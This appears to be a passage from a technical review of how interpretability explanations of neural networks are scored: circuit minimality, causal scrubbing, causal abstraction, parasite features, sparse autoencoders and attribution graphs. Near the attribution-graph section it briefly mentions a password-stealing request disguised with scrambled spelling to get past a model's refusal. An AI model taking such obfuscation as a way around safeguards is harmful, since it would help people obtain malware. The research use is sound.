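where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it gives x₂ for every input. Each circuit in the table reaches the grade next to it but not the next one up:

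| Grade | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The whole network passes the weakest grade, so that grade does not rule out the trivial explanation. In the second example, two components cancel each other, so removing either one alone breaks the circuit but removing both does not. The last two examples are faithful for every possible input but share no components, and only the last one matches the simple description "the network returns x₂".

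A common way to search for small circuits is to start with the whole model and remove components one at a time, as long as the circuit stays faithful. This is sure to produce a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores are not monotonic. For example, adding 13 heads to the naive 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small widened its faithfulness gap from 0.1 to 0.46.

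Hadad and colleagues use a proof of faithfulness instead of a score. They join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a region around the test inputs. A similar proof covers a continuous range of replacement values for the ablated components, instead of just zero or an average. They show that, under certain conditions, requiring both guarantees makes faithfulness monotonic.

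They compared this with the usual method of checking sampled inputs, on four sets of images that included handwritten digits and traffic signs. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed on the samples stayed within the tolerance throughout the surrounding region. All of the certified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. For one set of small photographs, they averaged 19.2 components instead of 16.5.

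Each circuit took about 50 minutes for those photographs, compared with a quarter of a second. The networks were small image classifiers, and verification programs cannot yet handle the largest current models. The guarantee covers only the chosen region and tolerance, so for a small enough region it would be easy to obtain but almost uninformative.

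## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping activations

Many explanations include claims about what each part of a circuit computes, as well as a list of the parts. For example, Wang and colleagues claimed that certain heads in GPT-2 small detect a repeated name. If that is all these heads contribute, their activations (the numbers they output) on one sentence should work equally well in any other sentence that repeats a name in the same place. Researchers can test such claims by swapping activations between inputs and observing what the model does.

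### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this idea into a general test. A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the model's computation, a simpler diagram of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping from each step of the algorithm to a part of the model.

In the post's example, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D outputs whether either check succeeded. The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input.

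The algorithm makes every swap that the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Choose a reference input and start at the model's output.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and has a role in the hypothesis, randomly choose an input on which that step of the algorithm has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that have no role, use their activations on a random input.
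4. Repeat this for the components further back, until reaching the model's input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of inputs, record the loss (a measure of error), and average over many runs.

A single run can combine many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood's tests. The score is the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

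Here L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are unrelated to the right answers.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The researchers first claimed that three attention heads pass on all the important information. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Further claims described how these heads get their information. Adding the one about the first two heads gave a score of 88%, adding the one about the third gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The most detailed account scored lowest because it allowed the most swaps.

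### The score of an empty hypothesis

For example, let a model's output be x₁ + x₂ + 0.5·x₃, where the inputs are independent, each with variance 1, and let the loss be the squared distance from the original output. The squared difference between an input and an independent draw that replaces it averages 2. Swapping x₃ alone therefore gives an average loss of 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, and swapping all three gives 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5.

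| Hypothesis | Inputs swapped | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs matter | None | 0 | 100% |
| Only x₁ and x₂ matter | x₃ | 0.5 | 89% |
| Only x₁ matters | x₂ and x₃ | 2.5 | 44% |
| Nothing matters | All | 4.5 | 0% |

The first hypothesis is trivial because it would score 100% for any function of three inputs. One commenter on Redwood's post described the claim that everything matters as the null hypothesis, the state of knowing nothing about a model. The second hypothesis is slightly wrong but much more informative, and anyone who chose by score alone would reject it.

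An informative hypothesis can also score 100%. For example, the hypothesis that x₁ and x₂ matter only through their sum allows swapping the pair (1, 2) for (3, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. It also rules out functions such as x₁x₂ + 0.5·x₃. The score is therefore useful for comparing hypotheses only alongside a record of the swaps each one allows. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while monitoring the score.

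In the post's other experiment, on induction heads in a two-layer language model, the researchers changed the hypothesis in the opposite direction. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. The simplest hypothesis about them recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then let information flow through more pathways, for example by allowing a head to compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one, and the score rose to 86%. Opening a pathway removes some of the allowed swaps, so even an arbitrary pathway would usually raise the score. This effect is probably too small to explain a rise of 51 points, but opening random pathways for comparison would show whether it is.

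A false hypothesis can also pass. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can even score better by ignoring a correlation. Suppose a model's output is the right answer plus two errors that are always equal to each other, each with a variance of 1. Together they add 4 to the average squared error. If a hypothesis treats the errors as unrelated, scrubbing swaps them independently, so they add only 2 and the scrubbed model does better than the original. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see whether any of them changes the result much.

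A few months later, one of the post's authors wrote about the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In the same comment, the author proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a separate task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. In another comment, one of the authors still called the measure the most reasonable available, but concluded from the low scores that faithful explanations of realistic models were probably unachievable.

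### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should preserve the model's behaviour. But a proposed algorithm also predicts how the output should change when one of its steps takes a different value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory that covers both kinds of prediction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping between their internal states under which they respond in the same way to corresponding interventions.

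Suppose a network receives four items and answers "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise, it answers "no". One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. For the base input (A, A, B, C), the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". For the source input (D, E, F, F), the left pair doesn't match. If only the left result in the base run is replaced with the one from the source, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". If the network implements this algorithm, replacing the activations that represent the left result with those from the source run should also change its answer to "yes".

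Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b}\big],$$

where P is the set of tested pairs of base and source inputs, and N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap. This tests more than ordinary accuracy does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. With two intermediate variables and sixteen ordered pairs of inputs for each, there are 32 possible swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the IIA is only 81.25%.

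A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons can miss it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those, and rotates the result back. Its method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation that gives the best agreement between the network and the proposed algorithm.

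A trivial explanation can also get an IIA of 100%. Its algorithm has one intermediate step, which copies the whole input, and that step is matched to an entire layer of the network. Swapping in the layer's activations from a source input makes the network give its answer to the source input, and swapping the copied input makes the algorithm do the same. The two therefore agree on every swap, as long as the algorithm reproduces the network's ordinary answers.

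### The non-linear representation dilemma

Even a detailed algorithm may pass the test if the mapping is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task if the mapping can be any reversible function. The proof considers only interventions that use values that arise from actual inputs, the kind researchers use in practice.

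The proof works because the mapping can compute the algorithm itself. If different inputs always produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse mapping can compute the algorithm's new output and produce activations that make the network give that output.

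The assumptions are these:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order, with spare neurons in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for newly initialised transformers, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs. The last assumption excludes untrained networks from the theorem, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

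In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks on the equality task described above. With linear mappings, the two-equalities algorithm had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the network keeps the separate equalities only in its early layers. The IIA was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear mappings, so those results no longer suggested this. A non-linear mapping also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

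The next experiment used the name task from GPT-2 small with the Pythia language models. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names are in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear mappings gave a perfect match for untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. A language model with random weights cannot predict which name comes next, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping.

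However, even when a perfect match exists, it may be hard to find or may not hold on new inputs. One algorithm for the equality task, which begins by copying the first item, had an IIA of around 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear mapping was too small to learn the match, which must exist if the theorem's assumptions hold. On the name task, the IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during the mapping's training.

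Networks seem to represent some concepts non-linearly, so researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss real mechanisms. But if they allow any mapping, a perfect score is uninformative.

### Restricting the mapping

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts an early proposal that a system implements a computation if some mapping exists between their states. Many philosophers concluded from a series of "triviality arguments" that this was too permissive. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction. The test with new names is a simple example of this approach.

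*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) says that three precautions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it: matching each variable to a separate group of components, penalising mappings that ignore causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this is not enough. They imagine a language in which "the man" takes the verb "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent English model follows that rule, but a linear mapping can make a model appear to follow it.

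Suppose a model's activations contain a number g, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and a number n, which is −1 for any singular subject. The model chooses a plural verb when n is above 0 and ignores g. Now define new coordinates

$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 2g, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad n = z_2 + 2z_1.$$

For "the man", z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1. Replacing z₁ with its value for "the woman", while keeping z₂, gives n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the model switches to a plural verb. Gender seems to control the verb only because the new coordinates connect two quantities that the model keeps separate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that suitable linear mappings exist whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

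The researchers found such a mapping for the gender rule in a Pythia model with a billion weights. Their second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Mueller and colleagues suggested in their benchmark that a language model might have a variable for this carry, although searches using rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear mapping of two coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates changed the tens digit as predicted, for example turning 91 into 81.

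But removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the variable was parasitic, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A map of how the model responds to different values of the two coordinates also supported this conclusion. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce the matching outputs. In these two coordinates, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

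### Complexity curves and untrained networks

Researchers can plot IIA against the mapping's complexity instead of choosing one class of mappings. Sutter and colleagues did this at different stages of training for the Pythia model with 410 million weights. An eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect throughout, including before training. Mappings with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task. The curve therefore gives more information than the best score alone. The 2025 paper concedes, though, that it has no principled way to choose a point on the curve. Researchers never settled an earlier version of this debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a model's activations.

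An untrained network is a natural baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the people's emotions. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If a mapping scores 100% on both the trained and the untrained network, the score is not evidence of anything that training produced. The paper also suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained model. For probes, comparison with random networks eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

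The paper calls this a low bar. A parasite feature would probably pass it, because an untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably changes the tens digit of a sum. Checking whether the model needs the coordinates, as in the addition experiment, is a better test for parasite features.

### Whether an explanation is unique

Several explanations may remain even when these checks exclude spurious matches. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts these explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

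The researchers first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and then for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. A circuit can have many interpretations because the same activations can fit different gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if values above 0.25 count as true, but "and" if only values above 0.75 do.

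They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable.

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

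| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that there were many explanations partly because there was so little behaviour to explain, since XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

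They leave open whether this matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be equally content with several explanations. It matters more to someone claiming that the network uses one algorithm and not another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons several explanations can fit. If the evidence is too weak to choose between them, researchers can allow fewer kinds of explanation. If the network really has several mechanisms that are each enough for the behaviour, researchers need more targeted interventions to find them all.

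Work from 2026 indicates that the problem extends to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones produce nearly the same output. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, these small differences in output don't change the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different but interchangeable circuits for copying words, and they also take their results as evidence that non-uniqueness persists beyond toy networks.

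Other circuits are not interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and finds that they function differently. In that case, the choice of analysis affects both which connections the explanation lists and what it implies about the model.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests pretrained language models from three families on ordinary questions. It tries every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. The search covers only subsets of the reported group, so it misses alternatives that use other neurons.

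## Learned features and the part they fail to reconstruct

Heads and neurons are convenient units for a circuit because the model already contains them, but they are often hard to describe. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of learned features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding.

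At each token, a layer of GPT-2 small passes on a list x of 768 numbers. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature in its dictionary. Its decoder then turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The decoder has 768 numbers for every feature. It multiplies those of each active feature by the feature's activity and adds up the results. In the standard version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, training minimises

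$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity of the features multiplied by a price, λ, which pushes most of them to zero. (Their own version instead keeps only the k most active features and drops the penalty.)

A trained dictionary amounts to a claim that every activation is close to a sum of a few entries from a fixed list. If training does not penalize active features, the claim can be empty. A dictionary could copy every activation exactly by having two features for each of the activation's 768 numbers, one for positive values and one for negative values. But any list of 768 numbers can be written this way, so the dictionary rules out nothing. If the penalty is too strong, no feature is ever active and the decoder returns the same constant for every input, which is simple but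 useless.

Combining the two terms does not exclude every trivial explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would need only one active feature at a time and make no errors, but it would reveal no structure. They also consider it unfair to compare the reconstruction errors of dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger dictionary can more easily get a low error.

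### Loss recovered

Even a small reconstruction error can damage the model if it removes something that later layers need. To check this, researchers replace x with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the loss recovered as

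$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where H_orig is the loss of the intact model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12, the dictionary recovers (3.3 − 12)/(3.0 − 12) = 8.7/9, or about 97%.

The result looks good mainly because the baseline is so bad. Its loss of 12 is worse than the loss of about 10.8 (ln 50,257) that a model would get by giving all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens the same probability. Against a baseline with a loss of 4, the same dictionary would recover only 70%. The rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 also matters in itself, because it lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token by about 26%.

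In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed restating the loss as the training compute needed to produce an equally good model. They had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a small difference in loss can mean a large difference between models. The restated figure is easier to interpret, but it still compares only averages. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would not necessarily make the same mistakes as GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations.

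### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic track what their dictionaries miss. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP layers from their inputs and can therefore replace those layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer test model, the version with its MLP layers replaced chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts.

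To study a single prompt more closely, the researchers add an error node at each layer and token position. These nodes supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, so the output matches the original exactly. The output would match with any dictionary, even one with no features, because the error nodes would then supply everything. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

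The result is an attribution graph, which shows how tokens, features and error nodes influence one another and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph supported a testable prediction that replacing the Texas features with features for California would change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did when the researchers made the replacement.

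Nobody can interpret an error node, but its influence indicates how much is missing. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely. Both scores use the absolute values of the effects coming into each node, scaled to add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with more weight for those that influence the output more. (This is unrelated to additive completeness and circuit completeness.) The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

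Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which promotes the output. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is only 0.8³, or about 0.51. Long chains therefore lower the replacement score. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but scored only 0.37 for replacement. Their graphs tend to have longer paths.

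A shorter path can also be less faithful. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all with Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version showed only features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really builds up the signal step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

#### How to get a high score without explaining more

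The replacement score also has a trivial maximum. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that keeping every neuron of the original MLP layers gives a score of 1, since there is no error. Scores are comparable only for similar numbers of active features. Zhuo and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over 100 prompts, show why:

| How the dictionary limits activity | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
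|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Fixed total, divided freely among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The dictionary in the first row reconstructs the MLP outputs worst, yet it has a higher replacement score than the one in the second row. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to its having more active features, so influence can flow through more paths. The last two rows use the same number of features, so the difference between them is better evidence of an improvement.

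Readers rarely see a whole graph, because it can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important nodes and count them as errors when they recalculate the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. A reader can therefore choose between a simpler graph and a more complete one, and can see how much completeness the simpler one loses.

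Neither score counts the computation that decides which earlier tokens the model attends to. The method takes these attention patterns from the original model as given. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features active just after that letter in the question. It did not show how the model determined that 1945 was the right year.

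Errors may also be concentrated on unusual prompts. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones that matter for safety, and an average over ordinary text would not reveal the problem.

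Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are from these successes, and they say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The success rate is subjective, but it gives some indication of how many prompts the method works on, which the graph scores don't measure.

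### Description length

*Interpretability as Compression* proposes a single score that takes account of the number of active features and the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each active feature, the sender must specify which one it is and how active it is. With L₀ active features, D features in the dictionary and B bits for each activity, the message needs at most about

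$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Adding features to the dictionary is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of active features enough to compensate. Using B = 7, they compare an ordinary dictionary for GPT-2 with two trivial alternatives:

| Description of one activation | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictionary | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 original numbers | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
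| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but it gets that figure by multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. With the correct figure, the ordinary dictionary still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. As Ayonrinde and colleagues concede, the comparison favours it because it loses 7% of the variance while the other two lose nothing. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. They argue that this number is fixed and becomes negligible with enough data. That is true for a dictionary of 25,000 features, but not for one that needs a new entry for every new text.

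A fair comparison must hold the error constant or also count it in bits, as surprise accounting does. Ayonrinde and colleagues held it constant in an experiment on images of handwritten digits. Dictionaries with few active features learned almost whole digits, which resembled memorised examples, while those with many learned small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that could occur in several digits.

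Description length can also show when to split a concept into narrower ones. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. A dictionary could have one feature for each concept, or three features for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, here 0.19 instead of 0.20, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But its description is longer, at about 0.954 bits instead of 0.938. If A and B usually occurred together, the three features would give the shorter description and the split would be justified.

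A short message may still be unreadable, like a compressed computer file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately and combine the meanings. Counting bits does not test this, and researchers usually assess it by labeling features in words.

### Whether better reconstruction brings more useful features

Most new sparse autoencoder designs aim to lower reconstruction error with the same number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues show that this can improve attribution graphs, but their scores measure how little influence the error nodes have, and better reconstruction tends to reduce that influence directly. Finding out whether the features are more useful requires other tests.

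Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. One measure, sparse probing, tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept such as a person's profession. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. A third tests for absorption, in which a general feature has arbitrary gaps. For example, a dictionary with features for "pig" and "mammal except pig" needs only one active feature for a pig instead of two. The sparsity penalty rewards this, although "mammal except pig" is a poor account of "mammal".

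A dictionary's position on the sparsity and reconstruction curve did not reliably predict its other results. Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations worse than several other designs but were best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved the loss recovered but made absorption worse. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly finds that dictionaries with comparable cross-entropy can differ greatly on these measures. Fine-tuning dictionaries to lower the loss clearly improved some measures for one design but had inconsistent effects for another.

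Some of the benchmark's measures are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of them, including two that delete the features linked to a concept and check whether a classifier loses that concept and no other. At some settings, both scores fell as the dictionaries received more training. On artificial data with known features, a dictionary containing exactly the right features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on one of these measures. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on these measures, so those wins are weak evidence. Sparse probing and the main RAVEL score were more reliable, and the audit did not cover absorption. Reconstruction error distinguished dictionaries more clearly than any of the measures of usefulness, which is a practical reason for its popularity but does not make it the right target.

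Dictionary features have also compared poorly with simpler methods. Chanin reports that Kantamneni and colleagues found probes based on dictionary features less accurate than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered models better than dictionary features did. These results don't show that the features are wrong, and a dictionary may reveal a concept that nobody thought to train a classifier for. Chanin also describes a more worrying result from Korznikov and colleagues, in which dictionaries with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing, causal editing and the quality of automatic labels. Good results on those tests may therefore not show that training found anything.

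Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders improve on the model's own neurons. They kept only the most active neurons, about 50 at a time, and trained a linear correction to their combined output. The corrected neurons matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs much worse. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly to match the original model's next-token probabilities, which probably gave the neurons an advantage.

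Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of these copies had a strong match in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the other features. The other features can still help find specific patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

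## Scoring explanations in words by the predictions they improve

A learned feature is hard to use until someone describes what it responds to, so researchers give features and neurons short labels such as "cities in Texas". One way to test a label is to check whether it helps predict when the feature is active. Typically, a language model reads the label and a passage of text, then guesses how active the feature is at each token. The label's score is the correlation between these guesses and the feature's real activity. Researchers test longer explanations in a similar way, including those language models give for their own answers.

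### Labels for neurons and features

A broad label can cover every token on which a feature is active and still predict poorly when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and 90 of those 100 are in the names of Texan cities. The label "places" covers 2,000 tokens, including all 100 active ones. The label "cities in Texas" covers 110 tokens, including those 90. The table compares these labels with having no label and always guessing "inactive". Recall is the share of active tokens that a label covers, and precision is the share of the tokens it covers that are active.

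| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Undefined | None | 99% | 50% |
| "Places" | 100% | 5% | 0.20 | 81% | 90% |
| "Cities in Texas" | 90% | 82% | 0.86 | 99.7% | 95% |

Accuracy over all tokens is a bad score because the feature is so rarely active that guessing "inactive" every time is right 99% of the time. A balanced test, with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, fixes that problem but makes "places" look nearly as good as "cities in Texas". Most of the inactive tokens have nothing to do with places, so predictions based on the broad label are correct for them. The test would be harder for the broad label if the inactive tokens were cities in Ohio.

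Even a precise label describes only when a feature is active, and leaves open what later layers do with it.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In the natural language autoencoders mentioned earlier, one language model (the verbaliser) describes a whole activation instead of one feature, and another (the reconstructor) rebuilds the activation from the description. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, comparing the rebuilt activation with the original measures how much of the original the description retains.

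Training starts with explanations that another language model wrote, and then improves both parts together. In the version that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) describes, training minimises the average of

$$1 - \cos(\hat{h}, h),$$

where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, so the description doesn't have to convey how large the activation is.

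An empty description, meaning the same text for every activation, can still get a high cosine. It forces the reconstructor to return the same numbers each time, but if all the activations point in roughly similar directions, one fixed answer will be fairly close to all of them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore subtracts the cosine expected by chance, c₀, and rescales:

$$r = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

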